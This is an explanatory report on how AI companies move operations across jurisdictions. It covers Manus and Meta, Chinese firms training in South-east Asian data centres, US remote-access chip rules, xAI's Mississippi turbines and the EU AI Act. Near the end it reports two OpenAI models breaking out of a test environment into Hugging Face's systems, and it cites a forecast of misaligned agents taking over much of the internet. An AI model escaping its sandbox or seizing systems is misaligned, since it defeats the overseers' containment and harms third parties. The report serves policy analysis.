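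The new investors valued Manus at $4 billion including their own money, or a little under $3.5 billion without it. If the earlier group paid about $2 billion, its stake had gained roughly 75 per cent within months. Meta got its money back but missed that gain. Manus's annual revenue rose from about $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million in June, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

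The authorities allowed Manus to stay based in Singapore as long as its owners were mostly Chinese. In December its Singapore office had more than 100 employees, and the company was still active in Japan and San Francisco, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). But some of its growth has returned to China. All 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is developing a product for the Chinese market. It has also considered a joint venture incorporated in China that could lead to a Hong Kong listing, though it will not start that process before 2027.

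### Whether Chinese law applied

Meta publicly defended the transaction by saying it "complied fully with applicable law". The word "applicable" leaves open the main question of whether Chinese law applied at all.

Several facts favour Meta. It bought from Butterfly Effect Pte, a Singapore entity, and said most of the employees worked in Singapore. The NDRC's order came from an office that reviews foreign investment, which normally means a foreigner buying a business in China. The NDRC therefore had to treat Manus as a Chinese business despite its registration. Tech Brew doubted whether Beijing could block the purchase of a company no longer based in China.

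China's case starts earlier than the sale. Manus traced its origins to companies registered in Beijing, and its engineers had built the product in China. If the code went to Singapore in July 2025, that transfer may have been an export that needed permission. Caixin's digest of its report, which is AI-generated and so only a rough guide to the lawyers' reasoning, includes two versions of this argument:

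- Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners pointed to Manus's own technology for interpreting requests, planning, using software tools and storing memory. This might match entries in China's catalogue of restricted exports even though Manus had no foundation model.
- Jason Jia of Zhong Lun Law Firm pointed to technology for learning users' preferences and sending them personalised information, but acknowledged that the evidence would pose difficulties.

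Meta's promise to end Manus's operations in China does not address this argument and may even have made matters worse, because a government that fears losing a technology has little reason to welcome the closure of the operations still in the country. Gordon suggests that Manus may not have been especially strategically important, but that Beijing felt it had to oppose such an obvious case of "Singapore-washing".

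A harder question is whether a team can count as an export. Much of what Meta paid for was the knowledge of Manus's engineers, who could take it abroad without sending a file. The Next Web observes that no jurisdiction has a settled answer. The Manus case did not settle the question because the parties reversed the deal without a court ruling. Meta had little to gain from a long dispute, because even if it had won, it would have owned an AI company whose chief executive and chief scientist could not leave China.

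The reversal also could not undo everything. Meta can return shares and delete data, but no order can remove what its engineers learned while working alongside Manus's for about five months.

### Why Korea could not do the same

China wanted to stop Manus from using a foreign seat, just as South Korea wanted to stop its issuers from selling tokens through foreign foundations.

| | Korean issuers, 2017–2018 | Manus, 2025–2026 |
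|---|---|---|
| What moved | The entity that issued the tokens | Headquarters, much of the team, then ownership |
| What stayed | Developers, advertising and most buyers | Some operations, until the sale |
| What the state objected to | Residents speculating on tokens | An American company acquiring the technology |
| What the state did | Ban, survey, threat of referral to investigators | Inquiry, exit bans, order to undo the sale |
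| Result | The sales went ahead | Chinese investors bought the company back |

South Korea was in some ways better placed to act than China. The Korean developers still lived there, while China could hold the founders of Manus only after they travelled to Beijing. But most of the Korean companies had finished their sales by the time officials surveyed them. As with Block.one, some buyers had probably resold their tokens by then, so refunds would have been hard to arrange. Manus, by contrast, had one buyer and a handful of large investors, and the Chinese investors had strong reasons to cooperate with the authorities.

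The two governments also had different goals. Korea wanted to stop the sales, which it could have done only before they happened. China wanted to keep a technology and the people who understood it, and both still existed after the purchase. In 2017, by contrast, the Chinese government wanted cryptocurrency exchanges gone, so Binance's move to Japan suited it.

Other countries could not easily copy China's method. In many of them, the government would need a court's approval to keep two executives in the country for six months, and the court would ask what they were suspected of. China's success is therefore better evidence that founders are an important point of control than that origin countries in general can bring companies back.

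### Other Chinese AI founders

There is more evidence about what Beijing told other companies than about what their founders did. In late April Bloomberg reported that the government was considering a rule requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent, had received warnings. In July Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

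Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expected the order to deter American technology companies from similar purchases. The effect on founders is less clear. If they stay in China, they lose American money and chips, and if they leave after building a company, they risk the treatment Manus received. Gordon thinks some will set up abroad from the beginning. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows how many Chinese-founded firms had moved to Singapore even before the order. Reuters had described such moves as accelerating, according to Tech Brew.

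Companies with only part of their business in China can also consider leaving that part out of a sale. When China blocked the Japanese group SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of the Swiss company ABB's robotics business, the two companies considered excluding ABB's Chinese operations from the deal. Manus could not do this because the product Meta wanted came from China.

### The draft export controls

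On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export control catalogue. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. The table combines this report with the commerce ministry's explanation in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

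| Treatment | AI technologies and activities |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure |
| Restricted | Other important large models; designs for some advanced AI chips |
| Simplified licence | Exports of open-source technology; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
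| No control | Foreign customers' use through websites, apps or programming interfaces; technology that is already public |

The line between an important model and an ordinary one is less clear. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) puts it at 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or certain leading capabilities, and reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size. This is a single secondary account of a draft, and the threshold may change.

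The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. They would also make it riskier to repeat what Manus did. A developer with a restricted model would need a licence before installing it on servers in Singapore, so the government could object when the technology left. China announced its inquiry into Manus about six months after the move, when Meta already owned the company. The rules are still in draft, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

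Manus might have escaped the strictest category, since it made a general-purpose agent and had no foundation model. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the list runs from advanced large models to agents, so a company like Manus could still need a licence, depending on how the ministries define an agent. A founder who had already published a model's weights (its parameters) could take that model abroad freely, but unpublished training methods might still count as controlled technology.

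The draft also gives companies less reason to move. A developer in Beijing could sell customers in Brazil access to a restricted model without a licence, provided the model stayed in China. Companies would therefore not have to leave to serve foreign customers, but they would still face American investment rules and restrictions on chips. Strict controls could, however, encourage founders to leave earlier, because a company built in Singapore from the first day would have no Chinese technology to export. Companies that stay could use the simplified licence for computing centres abroad to get access to chips they cannot buy at home.

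## Training AI models in another jurisdiction's data centres

Chinese companies were renting foreign computers well before Beijing drafted that simplified licence. Alibaba and ByteDance, unlike Manus, stayed in China and moved only some of their training abroad.

### What has to be in the other country

During training, many chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's parameters. The chips have to be close together in a data centre with fast connections between them, cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity. Engineers can start, monitor and restart the job from another country over an ordinary internet connection. They have to send the training data to the data centre, and they can download the finished model as a file.

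In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training AI models, the Wall Street Journal reported that June. Each engineer carried 15 hard drives. The team had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data, because large changes would be difficult once it had left China. They rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, according to Asia Times, and planned to take the resulting models home.

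A line carrying one gigabit per second could in principle have sent the 80 terabytes of data in about a week, so flying it was not necessary. Chips and electricity are much harder to move than data, so their location largely determines where a company can train AI models.

Malaysia's government said it was checking the report (Fortune (2025)). The Journal found no apparent breach of any law.

### Alibaba and ByteDance in South-east Asia

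The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were also training their newest language models in South-east Asian data centres, according to two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* identifies the models as Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao and says the companies leased from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia.

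Offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The timing suggests that companies went abroad to get Nvidia chips. OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* quotes a Singapore-based data centre operator who called South-east Asia "an obvious choice", because companies needed the best chips and the arrangement was legal. The operator earned rent from such customers and so had an interest in calling it legal, but American rules at the time supported the claim.

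Chinese policy gave companies a further reason to go abroad. By early 2026 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, but not its more advanced Blackwell chips. Asia Times reports that Beijing meanwhile wanted data centres in China to favour domestic processors such as Huawei's. A company that preferred Nvidia could avoid both governments' restrictions by using data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

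Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent, but Malaysia's figures give some idea of the possible scale. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the country has 117 data centres with a maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, though many of these facilities serve social media or online shops. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have bought large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of it for Chinese clients, but this is one person's estimate.

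### Why a company could rent what it could not buy

The United States is the supplier country here because its export rules cover advanced Nvidia chips even when the seller and the buyer are both abroad. It began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022. In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, also began requiring a licence to supply them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company takes delivery.

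ByteDance therefore could not do what the Korean token issuers had done and use a Singapore entity to get round the rule.

The export rules applied to the movement of goods, so they did not cover renting. A Malaysian operator could buy chips, keep them in its own building and sell computing time to ByteDance without anyone exporting a chip to the company. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, complained that this let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

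### Five changes in two years

American policy on these chips has changed direction several times since January 2025.

| Date | Measure | Effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide | None, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Limits on sales of the H20 to China | More training abroad |
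| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China, in place of presumed refusal | Some better chips available at home |
| May 2026 | Guidance that the 2023 ownership test still applied | Buying abroad still needed a licence, and renting could continue |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Suppliers need a licence for data centres that rent to them on a large scale |

The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, each country could expect approval for imports of up to 790 million "total processing performance" (TPP) between 2025 and 2027, and refusals beyond that. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, rates at about 15,800 TPP, so the allowance was about 50,000 chips per country. This would have capped the whole Malaysian market, whoever the customers were.

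The January 2026 change reduced the need to go abroad, much as the SEC's recent proposals have done for token issuers. Under the conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker sold for use in the United States, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS was thus already restricting remote use of chips in China but not rentals in Malaysia.

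In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 ownership test had not lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule, after exporters asked whether it had. It also said that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

### The remote-access rule

The rule that ended this arrangement took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two new licence requirements:

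- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In that case the supplier only has to file reports.

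The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. If each of the 300 servers in the Journal's story held eight H100s, their total would have been about 38 million TPP, three times the limit. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A company could still rent a few hundred chips to run a finished model or train a small one, but training a large model would normally exceed the limit. BIS also exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

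The rule still depends on control over chip exports. An operator that already serves large Chinese customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily remove chips from a building in Johor, but it can refuse to let the operator buy more, which is a serious threat to a business that must keep replacing its hardware. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule's position on whether earlier rentals were lawful is contestable, so some operators may go to court.

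BIS issued the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a rupture with Beijing. A supplier country may therefore be able to stop an activity but hold back for diplomatic reasons, much as the SEC dropped its case against Binance for policy reasons.

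BIS could withdraw this rule too, as it is an interim rule and open for comment until 19 January 2027. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse, and the House of Representatives has passed Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and require Commerce to track chips after export. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

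### Malaysia under pressure

Two days after BIS published the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators that they should comply. He did so despite Malaysia having good reasons to protect its data centres, which had brought in nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on 24 November, Malaysia told operators not to host or serve any of them. It had already said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

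Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the United States had threatened countries that tolerated evasion with import restrictions, new licence rules and blacklisting. The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor. The Seychelles and the Cayman Islands needed nothing comparable from the United States to register token issuers, and could host them without that risk.

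It is too early to measure how much training the rule will stop. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. The former project manager thought up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might never be built.

### xAI's turbines across the state line

Companies also move parts of their computing operations across state lines within a country. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It powered the first partly with gas turbines, running more than 30 of them for over a year before it had an air permit, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. For the second, Colossus 2, it put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and sent the electricity to Tennessee.

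In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it would not need a permit for these turbines, classing them as mobile because they stood on trailers and as temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation, alleges in its complaint that xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December. These could generate at least 495 megawatts and, by the NAACP's estimate, release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The number grew to 46 by May 2026, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*, and News From The States later counted 69.

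In March, three weeks after public comments closed, the state also gave xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. In July it set dates for retiring the temporary turbines but let 13 of them run past the 12-month limit that the exemption depended on (Our Tupelo).

The NAACP sued xAI in April under the federal Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to enforce it. The US Justice Department tried to step in and end the suit, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The court refused on 19 October, and eleven days later Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown found the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi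 had adopted. The state had told xAI that it was, but the state's opinion did not bind the court.

xAI could owe up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a single violation lasting a year. That may be a small price for opening a large data centre months earlier. The permanent turbines are on firmer ground, because Mississippi's permit board upheld their permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

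*Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (Aguilar, 2026) calls the expansion into Southaven regulatory arbitrage, because xAI crossed the state line after protests in Memphis had forced it to seek permits there. The timing fits, and Mississippi's exemption came before the first turbines. But xAI had also bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven (512 Pixels, *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*), and a power plant site close to its data centres would have been attractive under any rules. Tennessee had also not been very strict, since xAI had run turbines there without a permit for more than a year. Mississippi mainly offered written assurance and speed. Both states were subject to the same federal law, so the assurance has not protected xAI from a lawsuit.

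### What the companies were looking for

Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad for chips, and xAI went to Southaven for electricity it could start using quickly. The rules they avoided concerned exports and air pollution. The Financial Times, the Journal and Aguilar do not mention an AI safety rule as a reason for these moves.

Those accounts are weak evidence that no company has moved training to escape safety testing, because the reporters were investigating chips and pollution, and a company with that motive would be unlikely to say so. A more convincing example of such a move would be a developer that had enough chips and power at home, faced a new safety rule, and soon afterwards moved its training to a country that offered neither better chips nor cheaper power. Neither the Chinese companies nor xAI fits that description.

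Moving the computers would also have done little to help companies avoid most rules on AI itself. Alibaba and ByteDance still have to follow Chinese rules on services they offer in China, and the EU's rules apply to models a company sells there, wherever the company trained them. A rule on the act of training, such as a limit on training compute, would be easier to escape by renting computers abroad, as the Chinese companies have already done to train models.

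American chip export rules would stop some companies from training models in another jurisdiction's data centres. A Chinese developer can now do a large training run abroad only if the company supplying the data centre's chips holds a US licence. An American developer renting or building in Malaysia is exempt from the new country licences as long as its supplier files reports. If the United States adopted a strict law on training and American companies tried to move their training abroad, its present export rules would do little to stop them, although it could change those rules much faster than the companies could build new data centres.

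## The EU AI Act and products withheld from Europe

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies mainly according to where companies sell or use AI, so a developer that trains a model in Malaysia has to follow it if it offers the model in Europe. This is buyer-country enforcement, like the SEC's case against Telegram, except that the EU's legislators wrote the reach over foreign companies into the law instead of leaving it to judges. A foreign company can avoid the Act by keeping its product out of Europe. Meta, Apple and OpenEvidence, an American company that answers doctors' medical questions, have all withheld products from Europe, though only OpenEvidence named the AI Act as a reason.

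### How a foreign company comes under the Act

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model can do many tasks and serves as a base for other products. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The provider is the company that develops a model or system and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its work.

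The Act covers a foreign provider if it places a model or system on the EU market, or if someone uses its system's output in the EU, even when the system runs elsewhere. Without the rule on output, a bank in Paris could avoid the Act by having a contractor in Ohio score French loan applicants and send back the results. According to Recital 22, the rule is meant to prevent circumvention of the Act. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides courts, but imposes no duties itself. This one is narrower than the article it explains, because it covers output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that someone uses it there. A company whose customer forwarded a result to Europe without its knowledge would rely on the recital's wording.

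A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documentation and answers to the regulator. This gives regulators a contact, which they often lacked with token issuers. But the representative need not hold any of the provider's money, so a developer with no European assets could ignore a fine. The EU's main recourse would then be to keep the developer's model off the market.

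Copyright is the one area where training abroad might help a provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which allows data mining of published works unless the owner has objected. Recital 106 extends this duty to providers wherever they trained their models, so that nobody gains by training under weaker copyright rules. However, copyright law is territorial, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that it remains unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. A provider might have to show the EU a policy that covers copying done abroad, even though no European court would treat that copying as infringement.

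Critics say crypto firms used MiCA to choose a lenient national regulator in Malta. Developers of general-purpose AI models cannot do this under the AI Act, because the European Commission alone supervises these models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so companies still have some room to shop around. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose among national programmes for testing AI under a regulator's supervision. Companies would gain little from this, because the programmes can neither relax the Act's rules nor certify that a product complies with them.

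### Duties, fines and dates

All providers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, known as models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over the AI. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

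The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order changes to it. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so 3 per cent would be about $4.9 billion, more than Binance paid in the United States. Companies that use AI in ways the Act prohibits, such as unfairly scoring people on their behaviour, risk fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover.

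The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the Act's duties in July 2026. The table gives the dates as amended.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers; chatbots must tell users they are AI |
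| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of systems already on sale in August 2026; ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

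Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents foreign providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

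In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission had a legal basis for its questions because both companies sell in Europe, even though neither is European.

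In an open letter to EU leaders that month, several non-profit groups and researchers urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' statements about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

The AI Office may struggle to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

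### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

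Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta remained bound by all of the Act's duties and did not leave the European market over the dispute. A year later it promised to adopt tools for marking AI-generated content and to work with the AI Office on a "practical" approach, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). That promise concerned the separate labelling rules, which have their own code of practice with more than 180 signatories.

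### Three companies that held products back

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The main difficulty was data protection law, because Meta wanted to train on European users' posts and the Irish regulator had asked it to wait. Yet Meta planned to release the models in Britain, which has almost the same data protection law, so it probably objected to how EU regulators applied the law.

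Meta enforced the exclusion through the licence. Anyone could download the models, but the Llama 3.2 licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions. They could still use products that others had built with those versions. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4 in spring 2025, when it also launched a text-only version of its assistant in the EU and began training its AI on Europeans' public posts.

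Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals, for its decisions to withhold features from the EU. *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Apple held back several iPhone features in 2024, some of which reached Europe months later. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no release date. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* adds that EU regulators had accepted none of its proposals, and that Europeans would still get Siri AI on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset.

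The exception for the Mac supports Apple's explanation that the DMA was the obstacle. The DMA's duties cover the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac, whereas the AI Act would treat the assistant much the same on all three. Apple may still have had a choice, because it could have opened its phones to rival assistants on the regulators' terms.

OpenEvidence is the only one of the three that blamed the AI Act. In April 2026 it withdrew its app from both the EU and the UK. In its notice, reproduced in HLRnet's *OpenEvidence*, the company attributed the decision to "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about AI and named the AI Act "among other rules". The UK has no AI Act, though Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* suggests that British guidance was moving toward similar rules. Both the EU and the UK also regulate some software that helps doctors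 make decisions as a medical device, which could equally explain a joint withdrawal.

The AI Act does not explain the timing well either. The Act's rules for AI in medical devices were more than a year away when OpenEvidence left, and three months later the EU postponed them until August 2028. OpenEvidence may have wanted to avoid building a European business that it would later have to change. Its notice also invited users to "make their voice heard", so the withdrawal was partly an appeal to change the rules.

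All three companies are American and could withhold a product from Europe without moving staff or training.

### Staying outside the rules without leaving

A company that wants European revenue without the Act's duties may look for a loophole instead. Yew and colleagues borrow the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. They sort avoision strategies by the company's goal.

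| Aim | What a company might do |
|---|---|
| Stay outside the Act's scope | Put a person or a simple rule-based program between the AI and the European user |
| Qualify for an exemption | Present commercial work as scientific research, or call a model open source while withholding what others need to use it |
| Fall into a lighter category | Sell a teaching product as a general-purpose model, or train a model just below 10²⁵ operations |

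Token issuers used the last of these strategies when they called their tokens utility tokens. Staying outside the law's scope is the most relevant strategy for jurisdictional arbitrage because a company can do it without moving its legal seat.

Suppose a German employer wants to use AI to screen job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. It hires a recruitment company in Serbia and sends it the applications. The recruiter uses AI to score the applicants, and one of its employees reads the scores, picks ten names and emails them to Germany. The employer never operates an AI system. The recruiter can argue that it used the AI's output in Serbia, and that the employer used only a person's shortlist in the EU.

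The applicants still face much the same risk, because people tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. If the staff member always picks the ten applicants with the highest scores, the human decision is a formality. Recital 22 was meant to catch offshore arrangements like this, but Yew and colleagues think the staff member's role makes it debatable whether an AI system produced the result.

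A court might well side with the applicants. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. American judges have also considered more than the location of the computers. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to face recognition on its remote servers, but the court let the case proceed because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

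This is still mostly theory. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence of companies doing these things and relied largely on examples from other fields of law. The duties for hiring systems begin only in December 2027, so the German employer has no reason to try the arrangement yet. The EU could close the gap before then by stating, as Yew and colleagues recommend, that a human intermediary does not take a system outside the Act.

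### Whether the market carries the rules abroad

Supporters of the Act expect its influence to spread because few companies will give up such a large market, and because making one product for the whole world is often cheaper than making a separate one for Europe. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

There is some evidence that the Act's effects reach beyond Europe. Anthropic announced that future Claude models will add an invisible watermark to the text they generate, to comply with the Act. Amy Worley, a data protection officer at the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, told Axios that notices telling people they are dealing with AI have already spread. OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, and anyone in the world can read them.

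Unlike Siri AI, a watermark built into a model, a safety evaluation or a published summary is hard to confine to one region, so everyone gets it. A company can, however, block a country's access to an app with a few lines of code. The Act is therefore more likely to change how developers build and document their models than to guarantee Europeans every product built on them.

Critics argue that Europeans lose useful products while the developers carry on outside the EU's reach. Doctors in Europe did lose access to OpenEvidence, and iPhone owners there do not have Siri AI. But the Apple and Meta cases are weak evidence against the AI Act in particular, since Apple blamed competition law and Meta's difficulty was mainly with data protection. The leading general-purpose models, to which the Act's strictest model rules apply, are on sale in Europe, and most of their developers signed the code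 of practice. A company with few European customers has much less reason to stay, so Europe may lose more small specialist products than large ones because of the Act.

How much a withdrawal matters also depends on who would be harmed. When an issuer refused American buyers, they could no longer lose money on its tokens, which was what the SEC wanted. If OpenEvidence gave bad advice, withdrawing it would protect European patients in the same way. But a model that can break into computer systems can do damage in Europe even if it has no European customers. If OpenAI had left the EU before its models broke into Hugging Face, the Commission would have had no right to question it, and European companies would have been just as exposed.

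## Which AI activities could relocate

AI development differs from a token sale in more than who gets hurt, and most of the other differences make it harder to relocate.

### How AI development differs from a token sale

A token sale needed a legal entity, a website and a small team, whereas a frontier developer needs thousands of advanced chips in one place, enough electricity to run them, investors to pay for both, and scarce specialists. Training also takes long enough, and needs a large enough building, for the authorities to notice it.

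A trained model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in under five hours. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. AI development is therefore much less mobile than a token sale during training, but about as mobile afterward.

ICO losses fell on buyers, and the buyers' governments could reach the seller through them, but an AI system can hurt people who never bought it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds such systems, and this is his personal forecast, but the break-in at Hugging Face was a milder case of the same kind.

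A country whose computers were attacked in this way might have no leverage over the developer. It might have no frontier companies, make no chips and buy little AI. Its best hope would be an agreement with the countries that do have leverage. As a first step in that direction, the United States and China are setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### The warning that strict rules send AI elsewhere

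Reuters reported in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if the EU's AI rules proved too strict. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites both in a critique of the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race.

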